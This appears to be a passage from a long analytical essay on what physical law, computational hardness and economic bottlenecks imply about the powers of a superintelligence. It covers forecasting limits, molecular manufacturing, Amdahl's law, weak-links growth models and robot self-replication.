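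The tournament used the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for confident forecasts that are always wrong. Treating every possible answer as equally likely would have scored 0.53, and the volunteers averaged 0.30. For the rest of the tournament, the 100 volunteers who did best on the first 25 questions stayed well ahead of the 100 who did worst, which would not happen if accuracy were mostly luck.

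More intelligent volunteers made modestly better forecasts. The correlation between accuracy and a combined measure of intelligence was 0.22, so intelligence accounted for about 5 percent of the differences in accuracy between people. Political knowledge correlated with accuracy equally strongly, and working in a team correlated more strongly, at 0.30. For one of the intelligence tests, the correlation fell from 0.22 on the first 50 forecasting questions to 0.10 on the last 50, perhaps because practice partly made up for lower ability.

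These figures probably understate the importance of intelligence, because nearly all the volunteers were clever. They scored about as well as students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a test of resisting obvious but wrong answers. Height would similarly seem to make little difference in a study of professional basketball players, though anyone much shorter would struggle. We also can't infer from a correlation among clever people how well a mind far more intelligent than any of them would do.

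AI forecasters have been catching up with the best humans. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, which compares people and AI models on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The leading models had already passed the average member of the public. If they kept improving at the same rate, they would match the superforecasters around late 2026, though the institute's range was December 2025 to January 2028. Much stronger models have appeared since, so parity by now is plausible, but it is a projection rather than a measured result. Matching the best humans would also be little evidence of how much better a superintelligence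 could forecast.

### Is the remaining error irreducible?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that some tasks have a high "irreducible error", meaning error due to chance that no forecaster could avoid. They believe that people are already close to this limit in geopolitical forecasting, and predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections.

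The Brier score shows what this claim requires. If an event has a real probability *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the forecaster's expected score is

2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2(*q* − *p*)².

The first term is irreducible, and the second is the forecaster's error. If a government has a 90 percent chance of surviving the year, even an ideal forecaster will score 0.18 on average. Someone who says 70 percent will average 0.26, of which only 0.08 is avoidable. The volunteers' average of 0.30 includes both terms. To know how much they could have improved, we would need the real probability of each event, which we can't measure because each event happens only once.

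Some of the volunteers' error was clearly avoidable, because some volunteers did better than others and teams did better than individuals. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim, since they compare AI with the best human teams. The life-outcome results support their claim more directly, because 160 teams of researchers could barely improve on predictions made from four pieces of information. But the history of weather forecasting is a reason to be cautious about any estimate of the limit of prediction, even one that experts find convincing.

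The probability *p* also depends on what the forecaster knows. Someone who reads only the newspapers may give a coup next month a 5 percent chance, while the general planning it may give it 80 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is most plausible for forecasters who all have the same public information. A superintelligence with access to private messages could do much better, so its advantage might depend more on the information it could get than on how well it reasoned. It might also be able to influence the event rather than wait to see what people decided.

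Even a small advantage in accuracy can be valuable if the forecaster can use it many times. Someone with a 52 percent chance of winning each even-money bet has about a 31 percent chance of being behind after 100 independent bets, but less than a one in ten thousand chance after 10,000. Casinos make money this way without predicting a single spin of the roulette wheel. A superintelligence could make far more forecasts than any team of people and act on all of them, at least until others noticed and changed the odds. A small advantage would be much less useful in a war or an attempt to seize power, where it might get only one chance.

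## What physical law allows to be built

A superintelligence could often replace an unpredictable system with a predictable one instead of forecasting it. But it could build only what the laws of physics allow, and a technology may not exist today for several different reasons. No machine can send a message faster than light or give out more energy than it takes in, because some of the best-tested laws in physics rule these things out. A material that carries electricity without resistance at room temperature and normal pressure would break no known law, but nobody knows how to make one. Physicists know how to turn bismuth into gold, but Glenn Seaborg, whose team did it in 1980, put the cost at more than a quadrillion dollars an ounce.

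More intelligence would help most with things that nobody has worked out how to make. It can also bring down costs. Aluminium was a luxury metal until 1886, when two inventors working separately found a cheap way to extract it with electricity. Intelligence can't get around a real law of nature, though it might show that we had a law wrong.

Michael Nielsen's 1998 comment on Vinge suggests not expecting too much from new physics, because discoveries can add limits as well as remove them. Physicists had little reason to think that signals had a top speed before Einstein's theory of 1905. In 1982, two groups proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. Existing theories may therefore imply other limits that nobody has noticed. Nielsen concluded that even without knowing what future machines will look like, we can learn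 a good deal about what they will never do.

### Some firm limits

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a message to the far side of the Earth takes at least 0.067 seconds. To a mind that thinks a million times faster than ours, this would seem like more than 18 hours. Such a mind could run copies of itself all over the planet, but distant copies would have to work together like colleagues who communicate by letter.

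A heat engine, such as a steam turbine, turns heat into motion. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot worked out that its efficiency depends on two temperatures. In modern terms, the largest share of the heat that any engine can convert is

1 − *T*_cold/*T*_hot,

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. The gas in the best power stations burns at about 1,600 °C, or 1,873 kelvins, and the surroundings are at about 288 kelvins. No engine working between these temperatures can convert more than 85 percent of the heat, whoever designs it.

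Computers also have a minimum energy cost. The physicist Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least

*kT* ln 2

of heat, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that never erased anything could in principle avoid even this cost, though nobody has built a useful one.

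Seth Lloyd, another physicist, calculated the most extreme limits in *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000). A system with energy *E* can take at most 4*E*/*h* elementary steps per second, where *h* is Planck's constant (6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds). If one kilogram of matter used all the energy in its mass, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, it could take 5 × 10⁵⁰ steps per second. Lloyd pointed out that the inside of such a computer would resemble a nuclear explosion. No engineer expects to get near this limit, and a superintelligence might not get near it either.

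### How much room is left

The table compares the best of present technology with these and similar limits. All the figures are approximate.

| Technology | Best today | Limit | Possible improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind turbine: share of the wind's energy captured | 50% | 59% | 1.2 times |
| Gas-fired power station: share of heat turned into electricity | 64% | 85% | 1.3 times |
| Solar cell in ordinary sunlight: share of light turned into electricity | 39.5% | 69% | 1.7 times |
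| Carbon fibre: tension before it breaks | 8 gigapascals | 130 gigapascals | 16 times |
| Computer chip: energy to switch one logic gate | 10⁻¹⁶ joules | 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules | 35,000 times |
| Computer: steps per second from one kilogram | 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 10³⁵ times |

A superintelligence could make wind turbines only slightly more efficient, but it might improve computers enormously. The upper limit on carbon fibre's strength comes from measurements on tiny, flawless sheets of graphene. Ordinary fibres break under far less stress because they contain defects, so the gap depends mostly on how perfectly people can arrange atoms.

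Some limits apply only to one way of doing a job. In 1961 William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated the maximum efficiency of a solar cell made of a single material, and the modern value is about 34 percent. Engineers have exceeded this limit by stacking several materials that absorb different colours. The 69 percent in the table assumes an unlimited number of layers. A physical limit therefore rules out a result for a superintelligence only if it covers every method of getting that result.

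Total energy production can grow a lot even where efficiency can improve only a little. The Earth receives about 9,000 times as much power from sunlight as people use, so covering enough desert with ordinary solar panels could supply far more energy than everyone has now. Doing this depends more on land, materials and labour than on ideas.

### Growth near a limit

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for his early work on digital money, argued on his blog in 2011 that every growth curve that looks exponential eventually flattens into an S-shape. He reasoned that computing needs particles, and since nobody can reach new particles faster than light, the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth in the long run. He expected computers to keep helping to improve computers, and perhaps to speed up the economy, but thought each kind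 of growth would slow as it approached its own limit.

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 turned less than 1 percent of its fuel's heat into useful work. Engineers have since raised the efficiency of heat engines more than sixtyfold. Another sixtyfold gain is impossible, because an engine cannot produce more work than the heat it takes in.

One of Szabo's readers replied that the limit for computing is so high that it might as well be infinite, and cited Lloyd's calculation. A standard equation for S-shaped growth shows how far this helps:

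d*x*/d*t* = *rx*(1 − *x*/*L*)

Here *x* is the level of a technology, *L* is its limit, and *r* is the growth rate far from the limit. At a thousandth of the limit, growth is only 0.1 percent slower than it would be with no limit. At half the limit it is 50 percent slower, and at nine-tenths it is 90 percent slower. Szabo is right that exponential growth has to end, but this is almost no help in predicting the next few decades of computing. Even the 35,000-fold gain in the energy efficiency of chips would take about 45 years if efficiency doubled every three years.

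But a distant physical limit doesn't ensure that progress will continue. The clock speed of computer chips rose rapidly until about 2005 and has barely risen since, because faster chips got too hot to cool cheaply. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, because going faster burns too much fuel for what passengers will pay. Both speeds levelled off far below the limits set by fundamental physics. A superintelligence might restart progress in such cases, but the distance to the physical limit isn't evidence that it could.

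### Drexler's proposal

Yudkowsky's mail-order scenario ends with molecular manufacturing, the technology on which writers about superintelligence disagree most. Foresight Institute's *Feasibility of Molecular Manufacturing* traces the idea to the engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed in 1981 that machines could build complex objects by holding molecules in the right places to react. In 1986 he used the name "assembler" for a device that could join atoms in almost any stable pattern. Later versions of the idea replaced microscopic self-copying machines with a factory that fits on a desk. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group formed to develop one, describes a box that would take in electricity and simple fuels such as propane and produce large objects made of diamond-like material, with every atom in its place.

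Drexler makes his technical case in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. He chose designs that physicists could analyse with existing theory, rather than trying to predict what engineers would build. He made pessimistic assumptions, left wide safety margins, and calculated how the machines would perform. If the calculations are right, they give a lower limit on what is possible.

His treatment of heat is a good example. Atoms at room temperature never stop shaking, so a molecular arm can't hold anything perfectly still. If the arm has stiffness *s*, the typical error in its position is

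σ = √(*kT*/*s*).

For a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, σ is about 0.02 nanometres. Suppose a reaction goes wrong if the tip strays by 0.125 nanometres, roughly half the distance between neighbouring reaction sites on a surface. The tip will be at least that far out along any one direction about one time in a billion, but about 5 percent of the time if the arm is a tenth as stiff. This is why Drexler wanted diamond, which is extremely stiff, and why he thought his machines could make far fewer errors than the floppy molecules in a cell.

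The method describes how a machine would work once it existed, but not how to make the first one with present tools.

### Smalley's objection and the official assessment

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked the proposal in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a robot arm made of atoms would have fingers too fat for such a small space, and that the atoms it carried would stick to the fingers. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would hold a reactive molecule at the end of a tool and press it against the right spot, much as a cell's machinery brings molecules together.

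In his 2003 exchange of letters with Drexler, Smalley changed his argument. *Grey goo is unlikely* reproduces a passage in which he wrote that controlling a reaction takes "something very much like an enzyme". Enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in cells, surround the reacting molecules and guide them from all sides. Smalley added that known enzymes work in water, and that life based on water makes wood and bone but never steel or a silicon crystal. So Smalley thought machines that work like enzymes couldn't make the products Drexler promised. Drexler replied that chemistry guided by stiff tools would not need water. Neither could point to an experiment that settled the matter.

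Congress then asked for an official assessment, which the National Research Council published as *A Matter of Size* (2006). The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but it could not judge whether his factories were feasible, because many of the key ideas had not been demonstrated. Nobody could reliably predict how fast such systems would run, how many errors they would make or how much energy they would waste. The committee also observed that showing a structure would be stable doesn't show how to build it. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on reaching space by rocket. Tsiolkovsky turned out to be right, but the first satellite came 54 years later. The committee recommended funding experiments.

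### The trouble with diamond

titotal, the physicist who examined the falling apple, reviewed what happened next in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s and hoped to have nanofactories on sale by 2030. The first step was to place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale nothing can simply let go of what it holds, so titotal compares the job to laying bricks by glueing your hand to each brick, glueing the brick to the wall and tearing your hand away. The brick may come away with the hand.

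Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues calculated whether a tool would leave its carbon behind. In one simulation, a tool made with germanium failed four times out of five, but in a later, more detailed simulation it succeeded every time. They also found that two tools could fuse if they touched. The project's only experimental group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. Without clear images nobody could tell whether a reaction had worked, so the group switched to silicon. titotal concluded that the field was fairly dead and guessed that molecular manufacturing was at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if it was possible at all.

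Some of the work had gone on in private. A biographical note in *Frontiers of Longevity Science* mentions Nanofactory Corporation, which was already operating in 2008 and became CBN Nano Technologies of Ottawa after a takeover in 2017. In 2026 CBN published its first experiments in placing carbon, with Freitas and Merkle as co-authors.

### What experimenters can do now

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, report placing pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon surface. A scanning tunneling microscope (STM) usually holds a sharp metal needle above a flat sample. The team instead held a flat silicon chip above a surface dotted with upright molecules. Each molecule was both a needle for taking pictures and a tool carrying two carbon atoms, which were held by a germanium atom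 and capped with iodine.

To place a pair, the team first removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip to leave a reactive spot, then knocked the iodine off the tool with a voltage. They switched the voltage off and brought chip and tool together in steps of 0.05 nanometres until the carbon bonded to the silicon. When they pulled back, the bond to the germanium broke and the carbon stayed on the chip. This worked in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. They drew an X with nine pairs of atoms, and made chains of four atoms by attaching new pairs to carbon already in place. A pattern of two such chains side by side took four transfers, each with a success rate between 84 and 97 percent, so the chance of all four succeeding was about 70 percent.

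A companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), shows how much the result depends on the tool and the surface. On bare silicon, the same tool left its carbon behind only 107 times out of 197, and in many other cases it pulled a silicon atom out of the chip. Either of two bonds can break, and their calculated strengths, 5.21 and 5.18 electronvolts, are too close for theory to predict which one will. Blue and colleagues then replaced the germanium with carbon, which holds on more tightly, and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool kept its carbon and removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvins (−269 °C) and all 100 attempts at 77 kelvins. Good chemical reasoning can evidently help a great deal here, though the team still had to test the tool to learn whether it worked.

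These are the company's own reports, but they give detailed evidence against the strongest version of Smalley's objection, because the tools formed and broke chosen bonds without enzymes or water. The reports also show that titotal's description of the field as dead is out of date. They don't show that a nanofactory is possible. The carbon sits on silicon, nobody has built a solid piece of diamond this way, and each tool delivers one pair of atoms before the team has to move to another.

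Errors and speed are the largest remaining problems. If each placement works 93 percent of the time, a machine that can't find and repair its mistakes will complete a hundred in a row about once in 1,400 tries. A milligram of carbon contains 5 × 10¹⁹ atoms, and a single tool placing one pair of atoms per second would need about 800 billion years to assemble it. Zyvex Labs, which also pursues atomic precision, says a practical system would need billions of assemblers working together, and that coordinating them would take at least as much development as the arm itself. Drexler answers that the machines would make more machines, and that 60 doublings would turn one into 10¹⁸, but nobody has made the first one.

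### What living cells prove

Bacteria are the best evidence that molecular machines that copy themselves are possible, and each of us carries trillions of them. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes bacteria as tiny machines that take their surroundings apart molecule by molecule and build exact replicas of themselves, so that one becomes more than a million in twenty generations. Every cell also contains ribosomes, which build proteins by joining small molecules in the order set by genetic instructions.

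The usual objection is that cells differ from the machines Drexler proposed. Their parts are soft, they rely on random motion in water to bring molecules together, and they make proteins, fats and sugars rather than diamond. Cells don't show that Drexler's machines would work, just as birds didn't show that jets could fly. Engineers learned that jets were possible, and far faster than birds, only by understanding flight well enough to build them. The same could happen with molecular machines, though titotal doubts that a wobbly biological machine would be much good at holding the stiff tools that diamond requires.

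Cells are weak evidence that a superintelligence could have diamond machines within days, but much stronger evidence that it could eventually have some very powerful technology, since it could start from cells and redesign them. The National Research Council reported that researchers had already altered biological parts to work in conditions very unlike those in a living cell, and that many biotechnologists expected such parts to form the basis of future manufacturing. Even a machine as soft as yeast would be an enormous advance if it grew from cheap ingredients and made useful materials.

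### Design as search

Physics may allow a machine whose design nobody can find. A protein made of 100 amino acids, drawn from the 20 standard ones, can have any of about 10¹³⁰ sequences. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so no mind could examine every sequence. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, thinks the study of such problems is a better guide to the powers of AI than our intuitions about intelligence.

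The standard example is the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest route that visits each of *n* cities and returns home. There are (*n* − 1)!/2 possible routes. A computer that checked 10¹⁸ routes a second would finish 20 cities in less than a tenth of a second, but 30 cities would take about 140,000 years. A clever method needs only about *n*² × 2ⁿ steps, so at the same speed it would solve 30 cities in about a millionth of a second. Intelligence therefore helps enormously here, but the work still slightly more than doubles with each new city, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time.

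Many design problems grow in this way. An exact description of *n* interacting particles, each with two possible states, takes 2ⁿ numbers, which for 300 particles is again more than the number of atoms in the universe. Chemists therefore use approximations, and titotal says even these can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. A large quantum computer might do much better on this particular problem.

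Ramez Naam, a technologist and writer, used such examples to argue against an intelligence explosion. His calculation assumes that the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design one only √2 times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 percent as intelligent as itself. The pseudonymous researcher Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that the machine could do better by copying itself. Naam's calculation also assumes a fixed amount of computing power, but a successful machine might be able to get more.

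The essay's main reply is that people rarely need the exact answer to the hardest possible version of a problem. Mathematicians have found the shortest route through 85,900 points, because real maps are easier than the worst imaginable ones. By 2007 they had a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.05 percent longer than the best possible. Similarly, predicting the shape of an arbitrary protein chain is extremely hard in theory, but natural selection has kept chains that fold reliably, and AlphaFold only had to predict those.

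Gwern also argues that a small advantage can be enough. At his peak, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, had a rating of 2882, and a leading program of 2016 had 3358. The rating formula gives the program

1/(1 + 10^((2882 − 3358)/400)) ≈ 0.94

of the points. If it wins 94 percent of games, it wins 99.8 percent of five-game matches. Neither player can calculate chess to the end, and the program needs only to see a little further. This works because chess rewards whoever is better, however small the difference. In a race to patent a drug or outbid a rival, a superintelligence could benefit in the same way. A disease offers no such prize for being slightly cleverer than other doctors, since the drug has to work on the body.

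Other problems require an exact answer. A 128-bit encryption key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a guess with one wrong digit fails. At 10¹⁸ guesses a second, finding the key would take about five trillion years on average. This problem is hard in practice, but according to the essay, spies usually get around it by stealing the key or breaking into the computer that holds it.

However, no amount of intelligence can remove a proven limit, as Nielsen argued using a computational problem called Succinct Circuit Value. The task is to find the output of an enormous electronic circuit from a short description of it. A few hundred symbols can describe a circuit with more parts than atoms in the universe. Mathematicians have proved that no ordinary computer program can solve every case efficiently. Nielsen thought the proof also covered quantum computers; experts expect that they face the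 same limit but haven't proved it. A superintelligence would be bound by this limit too, though it could still solve many particular cases.

A proof of hardness rules out a method that always works, but it doesn't settle how well a good method works on the cases that matter. A commenter on the LessWrong version of the essay, *Complexity no bar to AI*, says that theoretical hardness is a decent rule of thumb. For example, sorting a list is easy in theory and in practice, while simulating quantum mechanics is hard in both. This suggests that progress on molecular machines would be slow. But evolution found the ribosome through blind trial and error, because organisms with slightly better versions left more descendants. A designer who could recognize slight improvements could follow a similar path far more quickly.

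A designer needs a way to score each candidate to recognize an improvement. A program like Lean can check a mathematical proof in minutes, but scoring a molecular tool requires a simulation or an experiment. The two simulations of the germanium tool on diamond gave success rates of one in five and five in five, and no one could have learned which simulation to believe by searching through more designs.

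## Turning a design into working technology

Suppose a superintelligence has designed a car battery that would work and would store twice as much energy as today's for the same price. Somebody still has to make a few batteries and test them, obtain materials for millions more, build factories, get permits and persuade carmakers to switch. More thinking would shorten some of these steps much more than others.

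| Step | How better thinking could shorten it | What would still take time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prototype | Simulations rule out most faulty versions in advance. | Somebody has to make the parts and put them together. |
| Testing | Well-chosen tests find faults sooner. | Wear from years of use appears slowly. |
| Materials | A better design uses elements that are already plentiful. | New mines and refineries take years to build. |
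| Factories | Better plans avoid mistakes and idle machines. | Concrete has to set, and suppliers have to deliver. |
| Permission | Applications are complete the first time. | Officials and neighbours decide at their own pace. |
| Adoption | Carmakers receive finished plans for new models. | Drivers keep the cars they already have. |

A car battery may go through about 1,500 charges in its life. If each cycle of charging and draining takes two hours, a laboratory needs about four months to test a battery over its full life, and testing a thousand batteries side by side takes just as long. A better theory of how batteries age could allow a shorter test, but the laboratory would first have to check the theory against batteries that had aged. Adoption could take even longer. The average car in the United States is more than 12 years old, so even if every new car had a better battery from tomorrow,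 it would take around a decade for the battery to reach most of the cars on the road.

### The speed-up formula

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, pointed out in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up only those parts of a program that the processors can share. The same reasoning applies to any process in which one part gets faster and the rest doesn't. If thinking takes a fraction *f* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

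1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. This is Amdahl's law. If 2 of a project's 10 years are thinking, unlimited speed saves 2 years and the project still takes 8. If 9 of the 10 years are thinking, the project takes one year, so it becomes ten times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | 1,000 times faster | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
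| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

When thinking is a small part of the work, making it ten times faster saves nearly as much time as possible, and making it a million times faster would save little more. Max More expected a surge rather than a singularity in 1998 for this reason.

Nobody has measured *f* for most technologies, and it depends on what we count as thinking. Suppose the 10-year project has 2 years of thinking and 8 years of physical work, and 5 of those 8 years go into building and testing versions that fail. Eliminating only the thinking time would cut the project to 8 years, but a mind that also got the design right the first time would cut it to 3. The useful definition of *f* therefore includes all the time that better thinking could save, even if people spend that time in a workshop. But engineers learn things from some failed versions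 that nobody could have worked out beforehand, and even a superintelligence would have to build those.

Amdahl's law limits the speed of a single project, but many projects can run at once. A superintelligence that needed at least 8 years to finish a battery might design ten thousand other products in that time. If people had enough workshops to build them all, many new technologies would arrive together after 8 years.

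### Weak links

Economists apply the same idea to how much people produce. Let *T* be the amount of thinking and *P* the amount of physical work, and give them equal weights. Output is then

*Y* = (½*T*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*P*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is close to 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When σ is very large, either can do the other's job. For σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to

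*Y* = 2*TP*/(*T* + *P*).

If *T* and *P* both start at 1, output is 1. Ten times as much thinking raises output to 1.8, and unlimited thinking raises it only to 2. But if σ is 1 or more, unlimited thinking brings unlimited output.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this kind of model to AI in a 2019 paper. Jones and Tonetti build on that work in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They summarize its conclusion as follows: bottlenecks may hold growth back, but growth could still explode if AI did all the work of making goods and finding new ideas. They call the remaining human tasks "weak links" because the scarcest task limits total output.

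Jones and Tonetti work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share *c* of the economy's costs, while nothing else changes. Output grows by a factor of

(1/(1 − *c*))^(σ/(1−σ)).

With σ = 0.5, this is Amdahl's law for unlimited speed, with shares of cost instead of time. Software is about 2 percent of the American economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that all the work a person could do from a computer makes up about a third of the economy. With their preferred σ of 0.3, perfectly automating all this work would raise output by less than a fifth.

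| Share of costs that machines take over | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One third | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| One half | 1.3 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

The result depends heavily on σ, which economists have estimated only for economies in which people did nearly all the thinking. The calculation also leaves out how people might adapt. Office workers with nothing left to do could take up physical work, and engineers could redesign products to need less of it.

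Total output is also a poor measure of what a superintelligence could do. Jones and Tonetti give examples of tasks that may stay with people for decades, such as running a kindergarten and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. If 5 percent of all tasks could never be automated, then with σ = 0.3, automation alone could never make the economy more than about 3.6 times its current size. But building rockets doesn't require either of those tasks, so machines could completely transform some industries while national income rose slowly.

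Jones and Tonetti's study of past growth supports both sides. They estimate that 87 percent of the productivity growth in American business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if machines had kept doing only the tasks they already did in 1950. Improving machines at those tasks alone would have achieved little, as the weak-links model predicts. But this also means that most growth came from removing weak links, which a superintelligence would try to do. The 87 percent figure is uncertain, because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how fast automation had spread, a method they call heroic. The figure also falls to 57 percent with a σ of 0.1.

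They then simulate the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is impossible, so that date marks when machines do everything in the model. In Jones's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30 percent and attributes the difference to earlier automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links. Someone can accept the formula and still expect explosive growth if they think machines will soon do the last few tasks.

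Weak links may make a superintelligence more dangerous even while they make it less productive. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that breaking one link in a chain can be very damaging, as when somebody uses AI to hack the financial system. Someone building a power grid has to get thousands of different parts to work, but a saboteur may have to disable only a few of them.

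### Redesigning the slow steps

The usual answer to Amdahl's law is that a superintelligence would change or remove the slow steps. In 1956 it cost nearly 6 dollars a ton to load loose cargo onto a ship by hand. Malcom McLean, who had moved into shipping from trucking, packed the cargo into metal boxes that a crane could lift, and the cost fell to about 16 cents. He achieved this by removing most of the dockworkers' work, which saved more than any training could have.

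If redesign makes the physical part of a project *r* times faster, the formula becomes

1/((1 − *f*)/*r* + *f*/*s*).

In the project with 2 years of thinking and 8 of physical work, making only the thinking instant gives a speed-up of 1.25. If redesign also halves the physical work, the speed-up is 2.5. To finish the project a hundred times faster, the superintelligence would have to cut the physical work from 8 years to about five weeks. The disagreement about superintelligence is therefore mostly about *r*, and how slow a step is today is weak evidence of how large *r* could be.

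Software companies already face a small case of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has hit a textbook case of Amdahl's law, because its AI writes code faster than people can check it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an automated reviewer now reads each proposed change before it goes in. In a test on old code, the company found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. That improves checking, but people would still have to find the other two-thirds.

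Anthropic could install its reviewer quickly because it was software too. Changing a physical process usually requires physical work. McLean's boxes needed new cranes, ships and docks, and regular container services across the Atlantic didn't start until 1966. A superintelligence that designed a much faster factory would have to build the first one using existing, slower factories.

### Robots that build robots

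After the first fast factory, production could speed up. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a rough note for the research group Forethought, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Davidson and Hadshar expect the loop to begin after AI has automated most mental work, and they divide it into three stages.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It monitors them through the cameras and microphones on phones they wear, and tells them how to work better. Davidson and Hadshar guess that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that twice as many people would do physical work because office jobs would have disappeared. Together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold. This estimate may count some gains twice, since a firm may be more productive partly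 because its workers are. In the second stage, robots replace the human workers and can collectively make everything needed to build more robots. The third stage is molecular manufacturing, which may not be possible.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how fast robots could multiply at first, assuming today's physical technology and unlimited AI to run it. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (The note gives these figures in billions, evidently by mistake.) If all of that value went into more buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years. Factories that ran day and night under better management might double it in one year.

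Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a robot would take to pay for itself. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock and matched the most productive people might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months. But that price assumes its makers can use existing factories. After allowing for the cost of building new ones quickly, and for savings on human labour, they again arrive at about a year. They are less confident in their appendix, where they end by suggesting "a few years". For comparison, the number of industrial robots in the world last took six years to double, and the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled in about two.

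The doubling time would then shrink, because industries usually learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect that the cost of a robot would halve after every one to five doublings in the number of robots, and that robots half as expensive would multiply twice as fast. If the first doubling takes *d* years and the cost halves after every *k* doublings, the time for any number of doublings is always less than

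*kd* × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 2*kd*.

With *d* = 1 and *k* = 3, this is six years. Growth would have to stop well before the end of the series, but the number of robots would increase a thousandfold in only about five and a half years. If the first doubling takes three years instead of one, the thousandfold increase takes about sixteen years.

Davidson and Hadshar continue the calculation from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots today to 100 trillion, which they think 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power. By then the number of robots would double in a few hours. Davidson and Hadshar use animals as a guide instead of relying on this doubling time. Fruit flies in ideal conditions can double their numbers in days, and rats in about six weeks, so machines complex enough to rebuild an economy might eventually double in days or weeks.

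This reasoning assumes that time falls along with cost, which often isn't true. A cheaper robot doesn't make concrete set faster or a ship cross the Pacific sooner. Getting from 100,000 robots to 100 trillion would also take about 30 doublings, far more than most of the industries behind the estimate have gone through. Davidson and Hadshar warn that they considered only robots. If factories, machine tools or power stations got cheaper more slowly and nothing could replace them, they would slow everything else down.

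Mines could also be the slow step, but a long construction time alone would not stop the growth. Suppose a mine takes three years to build and the number of robots doubles every year. Planners could start building eight times as many mines as today's robots need, and the mines would open when there were eight times as many robots. This would work if there were enough ore, energy and spare robots for the digging. Davidson and Hadshar argue that shortages of materials have never stopped economic growth, because people found substitutes or better ways of mining. But the economy has never doubled in a year, so people had much longer to find them.

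A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The industrial explosion* suggests avoiding the supply chain by making small artificial organisms that could breed as fast as fruit flies. The organisms could then merge and change form, as a caterpillar does, to become large living robots that could build ordinary factories. Nobody knows how to make such organisms, so the idea doesn't help estimate a date.

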